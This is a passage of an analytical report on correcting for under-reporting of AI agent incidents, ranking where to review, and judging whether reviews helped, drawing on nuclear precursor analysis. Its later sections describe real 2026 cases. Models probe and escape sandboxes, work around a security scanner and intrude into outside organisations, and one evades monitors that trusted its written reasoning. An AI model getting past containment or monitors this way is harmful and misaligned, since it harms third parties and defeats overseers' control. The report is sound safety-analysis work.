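|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form filling on the live web | 5 | 50% (assumed) | 10 | 2.50 | 5.0 |
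| Coding in internal repositories | 37 | 10% (audit) | 370 | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| Research on the live web | 18 | 60% (capture-recapture) | 30 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| Coding in an offline sandbox | 40 | 80% (assumed) | 50 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Coding in internal repositories rises from third place to second. It produced 37% of the reports but about 80% of the estimated incidents. Its reported rate was almost the same as the sandbox's, but its corrected rate is nearly nine times as high. Without the audit, the developer could easily have concluded that coding was equally safe in both places.

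Form filling still ranks first, but its rank is uncertain because it has only five reports. Allowing only for chance variation, the 95% range for its corrected rate is about 1.6 to 11.7 per 1,000, which overlaps the 1.1 to 3.9 for internal coding. Form filling has only 2,000 runs, so staff could read every transcript in about 100 hours. This would give the developer a count of the incidents that readers can recognise, without having to assume a reporting probability.

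### Tipping points

A developer can test the ranking by calculating how low a cell's reporting probability would have to be for that cell to overtake another. This tipping point is the cell's reported rate divided by the other cell's corrected rate. For internal coding and web research, it is 0.22 / 1.0 = 22%.

| Change | Tipping point | Current estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Internal coding overtakes web research | 22% | 10% (so it has) |
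| Internal coding overtakes form filling | 4.4% | 10% |
| Web research overtakes internal coding | 27% | 60% |
| Web research overtakes form filling | 12% | 60% |
| Sandbox coding overtakes web research | 20% | 80% |

The audit put the reporting probability for internal coding between 6% and 20%. That is below the tipping point of 22%, so internal coding ranks above web research if web research's corrected rate is right. But if web research had 50 incidents, its rate would be 1.7 per 1,000 and the tipping point would fall to 13%, within the audit's range. Internal coding would still rank higher on its best estimate of 2.2 per 1,000, but chance could account for the difference.

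Tipping points also help the developer decide which estimates to improve. The 80% for the sandbox was an assumption, but the sandbox stays last unless the true figure is below 20%, so an audit there can wait. Even if every form-filling incident reached the records, the rate there would be 2.5, still slightly above internal coding's 2.2, so the 50% for form filling matters less than the number of incidents in web research. Web research would therefore be a better place for the next audit.

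Each tipping point applies only if the other estimates stay fixed. Two smaller errors can together reverse a ranking that neither would reverse alone. If the reporting probability were 18% for internal coding and 45% for web research, their true rates would be 1.2 and 1.3 per 1,000. Web research would return to second place, although neither probability would have crossed its tipping point in the table.

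### Bounds when no audit is possible

Some developers have deleted the transcripts and some deployers never had them, so they can't audit. They can still calculate a range for each cell from assumptions they are willing to defend. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, called partial identification. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) suggests it as one way to test the paper's model of automation risk on incident databases.

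Without assumptions about reporting, the developer can conclude only that internal coding had at least the 37 recorded incidents and at most one per run. Its rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.22 to 1,000 incidents per 1,000 runs. That range is far wider than the factor of 100 beyond which Mengesha and colleagues advise against a verdict.

Even weak assumptions can narrow the range considerably. If the developer is confident that at least 5% of incidents in internal repositories reach the records, the rate can't be above 4.4 per 1,000. If it's also confident that no more than half do, the rate can't be below 0.44. With similar assumptions for the other cells, the ranges might look like this:

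| Cell | Plausible reporting probability | Range of true rates per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Form filling | 25–75% | 3.3–10 |
| Internal coding | 5–50% | 0.44–4.4 |
| Web research | 30–80% | 0.75–2.0 |
| Sandbox coding | 50–90% | 0.22–0.40 |

These ranges determine part of the ranking. The sandbox is last because its highest possible rate is below the lowest possible rate of every other cell. Form filling is above web research. Internal coding could be first, second or third, so the developer shouldn't give it a fixed rank. The developer might review internal coding early because its rate could be as high as 4.4, or look for other evidence first.

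Sometimes a team can justify a comparison of two reporting rates better than an estimate of either one. For example, it may not know what percentage of incidents reach the records in either cell, but may have good reason to think that incidents in web research are at least three times as likely to be recorded as those in internal coding. That is more than the 2.7 times needed to reverse the reported order, so internal coding would rank higher whatever the actual percentages are.

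More reports won't narrow these bounds, because the uncertainty is about the incidents that nobody reported. The ranges in the table also leave out chance variation in the counts, which matters most for form filling. A developer should write down its assumptions, and the reason for each, before it calculates the rates, to avoid choosing narrow ranges just because they give a clear ranking.

### A test with a known number of runs

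Public reports rarely include exposure figures, but AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) does. It describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times in July 2026 with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no evidence that they caused harm.

General security monitoring alerted staff to unusual network traffic, which led them to an unsanctioned action in one run. They stopped the tests within an hour. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert readers, and found nine more affected runs. A count based only on the alert would have missed those nine, although further alerts might have followed if the tests had continued.

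Because AISI knew the total number of runs, it's possible to calculate rates.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4–15% |

The overall rate of 8% depends on how often AISI tested each model. If AISI had tested all seven equally often and each model's rate had matched the one in the table, the overall rate would have been about 3%. The rates for individual models are therefore more informative, though they are imprecise with so few runs.

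The ranges may also be too narrow because they assume the runs are independent. AISI says the 19 actions formed a few connected patterns rather than separate incidents, mostly from one agent's sustained activity. Some runs also influenced others, because later agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left behind. Ten affected runs are therefore weaker evidence than ten unrelated ones.

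The test conditions make it hard to apply the rates to ordinary use. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. The task was difficult, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task couldn't be solved within the rules. Some agents behaved the same way even with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings. A company that multiplied 21% by its own number of runs would be assuming that its customers' work resembled this test.

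The measured rate also depends on what counts as an incident. In AISI's other cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs, compared with unsanctioned action in one of the 35 runs in the July count. Cheating included shortcuts that affected nobody outside the test, whereas the July count covered only actions against real people and organisations. Chance could also explain the gap, since one run in 35 is compatible with a true rate of up to 15%.

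Anthropic later used a different denominator. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic replayed part of the test from a particular point in a transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Starting every model from the same point makes the comparison fairer, but the 83% applies only to runs that reach that point. If one run in 100 reached it, the rate across all runs would be about 0.8%.

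AISI has also begun looking for similar behaviour in its older tests. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that AISI had scanned around 40,000 transcripts, more than 300 times as many runs as in July. The scan can find only what the software or its operators recognise, but reading a random sample of the transcripts that weren't flagged would show how much the scan misses.

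Future tests won't be directly comparable with those in July. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, then tightened internet controls, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs the tests. Fewer agents may now reach real people, even if just as many try. AISI could still compare attempts before and after these changes if it counts the blocked ones, but better monitoring may catch attempts it would have missed in July.

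## Choosing what to review and checking whether it helped

A corrected incident rate shows where incidents are common. To choose what to review, a team also needs to know how likely an incident is to turn serious and how long a review would take. It can combine these in a priority score:

priority = corrected incidents × chance that one turns serious × loss × share of the loss that review could avert / review hours

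The first two factors give the expected number of serious incidents in a quarter, and the whole formula gives the loss that an hour of review averts. For simplicity, suppose that in every cell a serious incident would cause the same loss and a review would avert the same share of it. Neither factor then affects the order.

| Cell | Reports | Corrected incidents | Chance of turning serious | Expected serious incidents | Review hours | Expected serious incidents per 1,000 review hours |
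|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form filling | 5 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.100 | 10 | 10 |
| Web research | 18 | 30 | 0.005 | 0.150 | 40 | 3.75 |
| Internal repositories | 37 | 370 | 0.0005 | 0.185 | 100 | 1.85 |
| Offline sandbox | 40 | 50 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 40 | 0.125 |

This ranking is the reverse of the order by number of reports. Internal repositories have the most expected serious incidents, but reviewing them would take 100 hours. Form filling comes first because it has more than half as many expected serious incidents and would take a tenth of the time to review.

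The score treats every hour of a review as equally valuable, but the first ten hours in a cell often find more than the last ten. Srivastava and Sah derive a rule for a similar problem, dividing a budget between preventing failures and stopping failures from doing harm. They calculate expected loss as the chance of a failure, times the chance that it leads to harm at a given level of automation, times the size of the loss. They show that the budget is best divided when the last dollar spent on each averts the same amount of loss. A review team can apply the same rule to its hours, and move from form filling to web research once another hour of form filling is worth less than the first hour of web research.

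### Which inputs are guesses

The corrected incident count for internal repositories comes from an audit, and the one for web research comes from comparing two sources. The other two counts depend on assumed reporting probabilities. The team can estimate review hours from past reviews. The chances of an incident turning serious are the weakest inputs, because the developer has no serious incidents to calculate them from.

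The team can work out how far each input would have to move, with the others fixed, before two cells changed places.

| Change in the order | Any one of these would cause it |
|---|---|
| Web research overtakes form filling | Form filling's chance is below 0.0038 instead of 0.01; its review takes over 27 hours instead of 10; web research's chance is above 0.013 instead of 0.005 |
| Internal repositories overtake web research | Their chance is above 0.001 instead of 0.0005; they have over 750 incidents instead of 370; their review takes under 50 hours instead of 100 |
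| The sandbox overtakes internal repositories | Its chance is above 0.0015 instead of 0.0001 |

The audit's estimate of incidents in internal repositories ranged from 185 to 660, and chance variation within that range wouldn't change the ranking. But the ranking could easily change if the guess about how often those incidents turn serious were off by a factor of two. It would also change if a serious incident in internal repositories caused slightly more than twice the loss of one in web research, which would move internal repositories up to second place.

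The sandbox stays last unless its chance is about 15 times too low, so the team needn't spend time refining that guess.

The guesses can also be too high overall. Together they imply 0.44 serious incidents a quarter, or about one every seven months. At that rate, a developer that had worked this way for two years would expect to have had three or four, with only about a 3% chance of none. If it has had none, its guesses are probably too high. Dividing them all by ten would leave the order unchanged but would divide the estimated benefit of every review by ten, which matters when managers ask whether the reviews are worth their cost.

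The size of the loss in one dramatic incident is weak evidence of how likely the failure was. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah calculate from the size of that loss that the deployment had a 98% chance of failing, but a deployment with a 1% chance of failing could have lost just as much on the day it failed.

### How nuclear regulators estimate it

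The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been estimating for over four decades how close minor events came to damaging a reactor core. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes two calculations. If something disturbed the plant, such as a loss of outside power, analysts estimate the probability that core damage would follow, given what had happened. If equipment was broken but nothing disturbed the plant, they estimate how much the probability of core damage rose while it was broken. An event is normally a precursor if the result is at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), though the threshold for disturbances is higher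 at some plants. The threshold is 10⁻⁴ for an "important" precursor and 10⁻³ for a "significant" one, which the NRC reports to Congress.

Few reports need the full calculation. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 165 event reports from nuclear plants in 2024. An initial screening removed 141 that met none of the fixed criteria, such as the failure of a safety system. Analysts examined the other 24 and found nine precursors. An AI team could screen its reports the same way, with criteria such as an action that can't be undone.

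An event at the Duane Arnold power plant in Iowa shows how the calculation works. On 10 August 2020, a storm with gusts of over 100 miles an hour damaged all six of the plant's outside power sources. Two diesel generators supplied the safety systems until operators restored outside power about 25 hours later. Debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling system, but operators bypassed the strainer and the generator kept running.

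Hunter (2021), in *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho*, estimated how close this came to core damage. The steps were roughly these:

1. Take what failed as certain. Hunter set the probability of losing outside power to 1, and treated the strainer as clogged and a fire pump as out for maintenance.
2. Let what worked fail with its usual probability. The generators ran throughout, but they might not have.
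3. List the sequences that end in core damage. In the likeliest, both generators fail, both high-pressure cooling pumps fail, and operators can't restore power within 30 minutes. It accounted for about 35% of the total.
4. Add up the probabilities of all the sequences.

The average estimate was 8 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 1,250, which is over 400 times this plant's threshold of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. The NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* notes that the emergency systems remained functional and there were no violations. A team that looked only at harm or misconduct would have had no reason to single out this event.

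The estimate is also uncertain, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³, a factor of 20. It rises to 7.8 × 10⁻³ without credit for portable backup equipment. Hunter used placeholder values for how often operators would fail to use that equipment properly, and multiplying those values by five more than doubles the result. An AI developer should expect at least this much uncertainty, since even a regulator with a detailed model of every plant has it.

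### The same calculation for form filling

A developer can still follow the NRC's steps. In the form-filling example, the agent submitted a form that it should have left as a draft, so the team treats that failure as certain. The harm would have been grave only if the form had committed the company to a large payment and nobody had been able to cancel it in time.

Suppose staff sample the forms and find that one in 20 involves a large payment. They guess that one in five of these payments would go through before anyone noticed the mistake. If the agent makes the mistake as often on forms with large payments as on others, the chance that a mistake turns serious is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, which is the figure in the table.

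The result is much less precise with ranges in place of single values. If between one in 50 and one in 10 forms involve a large payment, and between one in 10 and one in two payments go through, the chance is between 0.002 and 0.05. Web research would rank above form filling if the chance were below 0.0038, which is within that range. The uncertainty matters little here because reviewing form filling takes only 10 hours.

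The chance has to be an average over all incidents in the cell, including unreported ones. For internal repositories, the developer has 37 reports but estimates 370 incidents. If staff mostly report the alarming incidents, a chance based on those 37 will be too high for the other 333.

NRC analysts also look for safeguards that were out of action at the same time. A plant might find that one backup generator would have failed at any point in the past month, and that its other backup generator was out for maintenance for five of those days. The analysts search the plant's other reports for such overlaps, going back up to a year. But plants usually don't have to report the failure of one backup when others remain, so some overlaps don't appear in the reports. An AI developer has the same reason to log when a monitor was switched off, even if nothing went wrong, and to compare those dates with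 its incidents.

Core damage is so rare that even the NRC can't check its probabilities against outcomes, but an AI developer can check part of its estimate in staged tests.

### Why risk priority numbers mislead

Many engineering teams rank problems with a simpler score from failure mode and effects analysis, a method of listing the ways a product could fail. *Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* (2005) describes the car industry's version. A team rates each potential failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability of occurrence and how likely later tests are to miss it, then multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) explains that teams often choose to work on the problem with the largest number.

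The ratings are ordinal, so they give the order of problems but not the size of the differences between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but it isn't necessarily twice as bad. If an occurrence rating of 2 stands for one run in 100,000 and a rating of 4 for one in 1,000, a problem rated 4 is 100 times as frequent as one rated 2, though its rating is only twice as high.

The order can even depend on which numbers the team used to label the levels of a scale. Suppose problem A has ratings of 9, 2 and 4, which multiply to a score of 72, and problem B has ratings of 4, 5 and 4, which multiply to 80, so B ranks first. If the team had labelled A's level of occurrence 3 instead of 2, A would score 108 and rank first, even though the levels would still be in the right order and neither problem would have changed.

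Very different problems can also get the same score. The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different scores. A disastrous failure that almost never happens (10 × 1 × 6) and a trivial one that happens constantly (1 × 10 × 6) both score 60.

The priority score also multiplies guesses, but they are guesses about quantities. Evidence can show that a chance of 0.005 is too high, but no observation can show that a severity of 6 should have been 5. A team that can't defend a figure like 0.005 can use the nearest power of ten, such as one in 100 or one in 1,000, and multiply those figures to get a rough but meaningful result. The three ratings are still useful for discussion if the team doesn't multiply them.

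### Reserving hours for random and silent settings

If a team always reviews the cells with the highest scores, its reviews can produce records that seem to justify its choices. Suppose two code repositories each have 20 incidents a quarter, and staff report about two of them. One quarter, by chance, the first repository has three reports and the second has one. The team reviews the first and finds eight more incidents. The records now contain 11 incidents for the first repository and one for the second, so the team reviews the first again, even though the two are equally dangerous.

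It helps to leave incidents found by reviewers out of the counts that determine the next review, or to divide their number by the hours reviewers spent. But neither adjustment helps with a setting that nobody reports on. If an agent makes 5,000 runs in a new setting without a single report, the rate of reported incidents is probably below 0.6 per 1,000 runs, by the rule of thumb given earlier. If only one incident in ten reaches the records, the actual rate could be six per 1,000, which is higher than the estimate for form filling.

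The developer should therefore reserve part of its time for settings it isn't already reviewing. If it has 100 hours this quarter, it could spend 80 on the ranked list, which covers form filling, web research and the first 30 hours on internal repositories. It could spend the other 20 on a random sample of the unreviewed settings, with half the draws from settings that have no reports. It has to draw the sample from a list based on the run logs, because a list based on reports would leave out the settings that have none.

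Event reports miss some dangerous conditions even in the nuclear industry, where reporting is compulsory. An inspection found one of the ten precursors that Hunter lists for 2024 without any event report from the plant, so a team that started only from reports would have missed it. The NRC doesn't choose its inspections at random, so this isn't evidence for random review in particular.

One objection to reserving time for random review is that it uses scarce hours where reviewers expect to find little. If targeted review finds 0.2 faults an hour and random review finds 0.05, moving 20 hours a quarter from targeted to random review would find three fewer faults, one of which could cause the next serious incident.

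A team without a reserve can't know that this loss is only three faults, because the figure of 0.05 comes from random review. The priority score depends on the same reports and guesses that might be wrong, so a team that reviews only high-scoring cells won't find out if it gave a dangerous cell a low score. The reserve can shrink if random review keeps finding nothing important, but it shouldn't disappear, because a new model or tool can make a quiet setting dangerous. If the team already knows of a dangerous fault, it should repair that first, using time from outside both budgets.

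The 20 per cent reserve is a compromise. With a much smaller reserve, it would take years to learn whether the ranking works, while a much larger one would delay reviews of known weak points. A team with only 20 hours a quarter could instead choose every fifth review at random.

### What reviewers do

The form-filling review could go as follows.

1. **Read transcripts.** Reviewers start with the five reported runs, then read ordinary ones from the same cell. The uneventful runs show whether the agent usually respects an instruction to leave a form as a draft, or has simply not had many chances to ignore one. Ezell and colleagues recommend that investigators also get system documentation and information about the tools. The cause may not be visible in what the agent wrote. They describe a customer support agent that gives generic advice because a limit on requests sometimes stops it from looking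 up the customer's orders.
2. **Reproduce the fault.** Reviewers replay the task in the same build. Because outputs vary, one replay proves little. Suppose the agent submits the form in 12 of 40 replays, or 30%. If the reviewers had stopped after five, they would have had a 17% chance of seeing nothing wrong.
3. **Vary the conditions.** Reviewers change one thing at a time. The record shows that the developer introduced a new system prompt three days before the incident. With the old prompt, the agent submits the form in two of 40 replays, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. With a more visible "save draft" button, it still submits in 11. The new prompt is therefore the likelier cause.
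4. **Raise the stakes in isolation.** Reviewers build a copy of a payment form and see whether the agent takes more care. The copy must have no route to the live web, because in the visa case the model found the real form when the practice one failed.
5. **Change permissions or training.** The developer restores the old wording and adds an approval step before any submission.
6. **Assign an owner.** One named person is responsible for the repair and has a date by which to finish it. Ezell and colleagues' distinction between system and contextual causes can help with the choice. If text on a web page hijacks an agent, for example, the people who build the system can filter its inputs better, and those who deploy it can block sites known to carry such text.
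7. **Verify the fix.** Someone other than the owner repeats the replays, along with some new variations, and checks that the agent still submits forms when it should.

The high-stakes test can change the priority score as well as the repair. Suppose the agent submits the payment form in four of 40 replays, or 10%, compared with 30% for ordinary forms. Large payments then make up about 1.7% of its unwanted submissions instead of 5%, and the estimated chance of one turning serious falls from 0.01 to about 0.003. At that figure, form filling would have ranked behind web research. But the agent might have recognised the test and acted more cautiously than usual, so the team shouldn't lower the estimate on this evidence alone.

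It is usually safer to change an agent's permissions before retraining it. An approval step works whatever the reason for the agent's behaviour, as long as the person approving reads what is on the screen. But it protects only the tasks that have it, and a model that ignores "leave it as a draft" may ignore similar instructions elsewhere. Training can change the behaviour everywhere, but the results are less certain. Baker and others, cited by Ezell and colleagues, found that penalising models for reasoning about how to cheat can lead them to hide the undesirable behaviour. A cleaner transcript after training is therefore weak evidence that the fault is gone, so reviewers should count the agent's actions.

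Confirming that a repair worked takes more replays than finding the problem. If the agent submits no forms in 40 replays after the repair, its true submission rate could still be as high as 7.5%. The team would need about 300 replays without a submission to conclude that the rate is probably below 1%. Software can run these replays because it can check whether the agent submitted the form.

Once reviewers understand a fault, they should look for it in similar settings. After the storm at Duane Arnold, NRC staff estimated the risk from a similar event at eight other plants. The NRC's *Summary of Risk Analysis Results and Insights* says the staff chose plants of diverse designs. The AI developer could search for every task where the new system prompt applies and the agent has permission to submit, order or delete something.

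### Closing the loop

Reliability engineers use a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, or FRACAS, for this kind of work. Staff report each failure, engineers find its cause and correct it, and someone then checks that the correction works. The system is called "closed-loop" because nobody may close a report until the correction passes this check. If the failure comes back, the report is reopened.

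The discipline matters because organisations often know about a problem and fail to fix it. Hunter reviewed precursors from 2015 to 2024 and looked at those in which inspectors had found a failing by the plant that greatly affected the risk. The most likely reasons were inadequate procedures and ineffective corrective action programmes, which are the plants' own arrangements for fixing known problems.

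The review described above differs from FRACAS mainly in that it starts with a setting rather than a failure. It can find faults that haven't caused an incident yet, while FRACAS works well for reported faults. A developer needs both, and can put the faults that reviewers find into the same system as the reported ones, where each has an owner and a check before it is closed.

A model is also harder to diagnose than most equipment. An engineer can often take a failed pump apart and find the cracked part, but reviewers may learn that the new system prompt makes unwanted submissions more common without learning why, and have to close the report based on the replays. That is acceptable if the replays cover realistic conditions, but a new model may respond differently to the same prompt. The developer should keep the replays, run them again on every new version, and reopen the original report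 if the unwanted submissions return. Reopening it instead of filing a new one lets the next reviewer see what the team has already tried.

### Whether targeting works

Serious incidents are too rare to show whether the reviews worked, although a drop in their number is the most obvious measure of success. At 0.44 a quarter, the developer would expect about 1.8 in four quarters, or 0.9 if its reviews halved the risk. The chance of a year without any would then be 41%, compared with 17% if the reviews had done nothing, so one such year couldn't show whether the reviews had helped.

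The random reserve makes a quicker test possible. Suppose reviewers find 16 distinct faults in the 80 targeted hours and one in the 20 random hours. That is 0.2 an hour against 0.05, a fourfold yield. If targeting made no difference, each of the 17 faults would have had an 80% chance of turning up in the targeted hours, because those were 80% of the hours. The probability that at least 16 of the 17 would turn up there is

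17 × 0.8¹⁶ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁷ = 0.12

So a result that looks strong would occur by chance about one time in eight even if the ranking were no better than random choice. The 95% range for the ratio of the two yields is about 0.6 to 170, so the ranking could be slightly worse than random choice or far better.

Repeating the comparison is a faster way to settle the question than debating it. If the next quarter produced the same numbers, the totals would be 32 faults in 160 hours against two in 40, and the probability would fall to about 2%. Splitting the hours equally, 50 each, would give more information per quarter, but at these yields it would find only 12 or 13 faults instead of 17.

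Several things can make targeted review look better than it is. Reviewers who know that a cell ranked first may search it harder or accept weaker evidence of a fault. Where possible, the team should mix transcripts from the targeted and random groups and hide which is which. Randomly chosen settings can also be unfamiliar, so reviewers spend more of their time learning the tools, which they can record separately. The team should count distinct faults, not occurrences.

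A count of faults also doesn't measure how dangerous they are. Over the ten years to 2024, the NRC identified 74 precursors, and Hunter found that two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. If risk is spread as unevenly across AI faults, the one fault from random review could matter more than the 16 from targeted review. The team should also estimate how many serious incidents each fault would be expected to cause and compare the totals for the two kinds of review, even though the estimates will be rough.

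### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Teams often judge a review by whether reports fell afterwards. This makes almost any review look successful, because a count that was unusually high partly by chance will usually be lower next time (regression to the mean).

Suppose a developer has 40 cells that each average two reports a quarter, and reviews every cell with five or more. In a typical quarter, about two cells will reach five by chance alone, with an average of 5.4 reports. Next quarter those cells will average two again, a fall of 63%, even if the reviewers did nothing.

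The team could make the same mistake with form filling. It had five reports, but after shrinkage its estimated rate was 2.8 times the average, which would produce only 1.4 reports in another 2,000 runs. A fall from five reports to one or two could therefore happen without any improvement. The team can guard against this mistake by comparing the next count with the shrunken estimate. If enough cells qualify for review, a better method is to review a random half now and the rest next quarter. Both halves will regress to the mean, so if reports fall further in the reviewed half than in the other, the review is probably the reason. The team shouldn't delay reviewing a cell that it already knows has a dangerous fault.

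Reports can also rise after a good review. Staff who have just talked to reviewers know better what to report, and may be more willing to report it once they have seen a problem fixed. Suppose the review of form filling reduces incidents from 10 a quarter to eight, and raises the share that staff report from 50% to 90%. Reports will rise from five to about seven, and a manager who looked only at reports would conclude that the review had made things worse.

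The same ambiguity affects much larger systems. The US Department of Energy's event reports rose from 947 in the 2022 fiscal year to 1,104 in 2023, then fell to 917 by 2025, according to its *OES ORPS Fiscal Years 2022-2025 In Review* (2026). These totals alone can't show whether the department's sites became safer. The department advises readers to consider changes in workforce activity, operational demand and reporting practices before interpreting such trends.

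A developer can avoid most of this ambiguity by measuring something that doesn't depend on who reports, such as the results of the same staged replays before and after the repair, or random samples of transcripts from both periods. If the approval step cuts the chance of a form-filling incident turning serious from 0.01 to 0.001, the cell's score falls from 10 to 1 per 1,000 review hours. Form filling then drops from first place to third, even if it produces as many reports as before.

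## How Anthropic and OpenAI handled minor incidents in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts in 2026 of minor incidents involving their own models, so their practice can be compared with the review process described so far. OpenAI paused a model because of minor incidents and built new tests from them. Anthropic found most of its minor incidents only after OpenAI's models breached another company, which prompted Anthropic to look for serious cases of its own.

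### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) is about a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that OpenAI had not anticipated in its existing tests.

In one incident, OpenAI had the model compete on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for code. The sandbox was supposed to block posting to GitHub. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and posted the results. OpenAI soon withdrew the post, but rivals had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it.

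In another incident, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model worked around the scanner and told the user it was doing so. Both incidents are plausible precursors, because the harm from getting past a security control depends largely on what the control protects.

OpenAI paused access to the model. The company then wrote tests based on the incidents, trained the model to retain its instructions during long runs, and made it easier for users to see what the model was doing. It also built a monitor that evaluates whole runs, because a sequence of steps can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable. OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before 20 July.

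Before doing so, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no counts, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was.

The severity ratings are also debatable. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. It was a near miss, since the command did nothing only because it timed out. The same command could have done much more damage on a machine running an important service.

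### Whether those incidents foretold the Hugging Face breach

On 21 July, the day after that post, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's working systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, one agent entered an outside system because that system held information about the project behind the benchmark the agent was trying to solve.

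The breach resembles the earlier incidents in that models found a flaw in a sandbox meant to contain them and looked outside the task for material that could help them complete it. But these accounts don't establish that the incidents shared a model, a setting or a flaw. OpenAI's post describes one model and doesn't mention Hugging Face, while the breach involved several models. The benchmark incident happened in a test of AI research, and the breach in a test of hacking skills.

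OpenAI therefore had a relevant warning, whether or not the same model was responsible. The obvious next step was to check the sandboxes in other evaluations. The changes OpenAI lists in its post all concern the long-horizon model, its monitoring and its users. They may have made that model safer, but they don't show that OpenAI used the incidents to find weak points elsewhere.

### Anthropic's search

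Anthropic began its own review because of OpenAI's disclosure. It admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had previously monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had generally used software to review only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

| Date | What Anthropic did | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| 23–24 July | Searched 141,006 cybersecurity runs that might have had internet access | Three intrusions into real organisations, the earliest from April |
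| August | Gathered transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator | Runs that the first search had missed, including a fourth intrusion from January |
| By 9 September | Scanned about 481 million transcripts | The same four intrusions and nothing else as severe |
| Late September | Examined further cases | The false police tip and other minor incidents |
| 9 October | Published the minor incidents | |

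Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the July search. The three intrusions involved six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Without the search, these incidents might have gone unrecorded.

The first search missed the January intrusion because the relevant transcripts weren't among the 141,006 runs it covered.

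Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider scan. Software first looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Anthropic's model Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The scan found all four known intrusions, which is encouraging but limited evidence that it works. A scan that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

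Using a model to review transcripts also risks missing incidents. When Anthropic tested a separate set of monitors on the main incidents, they missed the one involving its model Mythos 5 because they relied on the model's written reasoning, which described its surroundings as simulated. The wide scan caught that incident but left about 472 million transcripts without further review. Even if a random sample of 3,000 of those contained no incidents, the rest could still contain some 470,000.

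### The four intrusions

All four intrusions happened in hacking exercises built by an outside partner, which Anthropic named in July as the security company Irregular. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed. The others broke into the systems of real organisations.

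The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* interprets the four incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, not four separate model failures. How surprising it is that all four came from one partner's exercises depends on that partner's share of the runs. If the partner had built 90% of the exercises, four independent incidents would all come from it about 66% of the time. If it had built 25%, they would do so only 0.4% of the time. However, the incidents weren't independent. If a single misunderstanding about internet access caused all of them, the developer has one containment fault to fix and four incidents to record under it.

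The supply-chain explanation covers how the models reached the internet, but not what they did there. Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions in AISI's July tests, where a different organisation had deliberately given it access.

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which is a fault in how a model tends to act. It based this on the models' written reasoning, which often described real systems as part of a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. It now also blamed the models' tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing and their willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

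The change was based partly on experiments. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions.

In July Anthropic noted that one model had stopped its attack once it recognised that the target was real. In another experiment, Anthropic replayed that run from various points and the model usually continued the attack, so the stop may have been luck. A reviewer who read only the original transcript would have overestimated how reliably the model shows restraint.

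### The minor incidents by time, place and task

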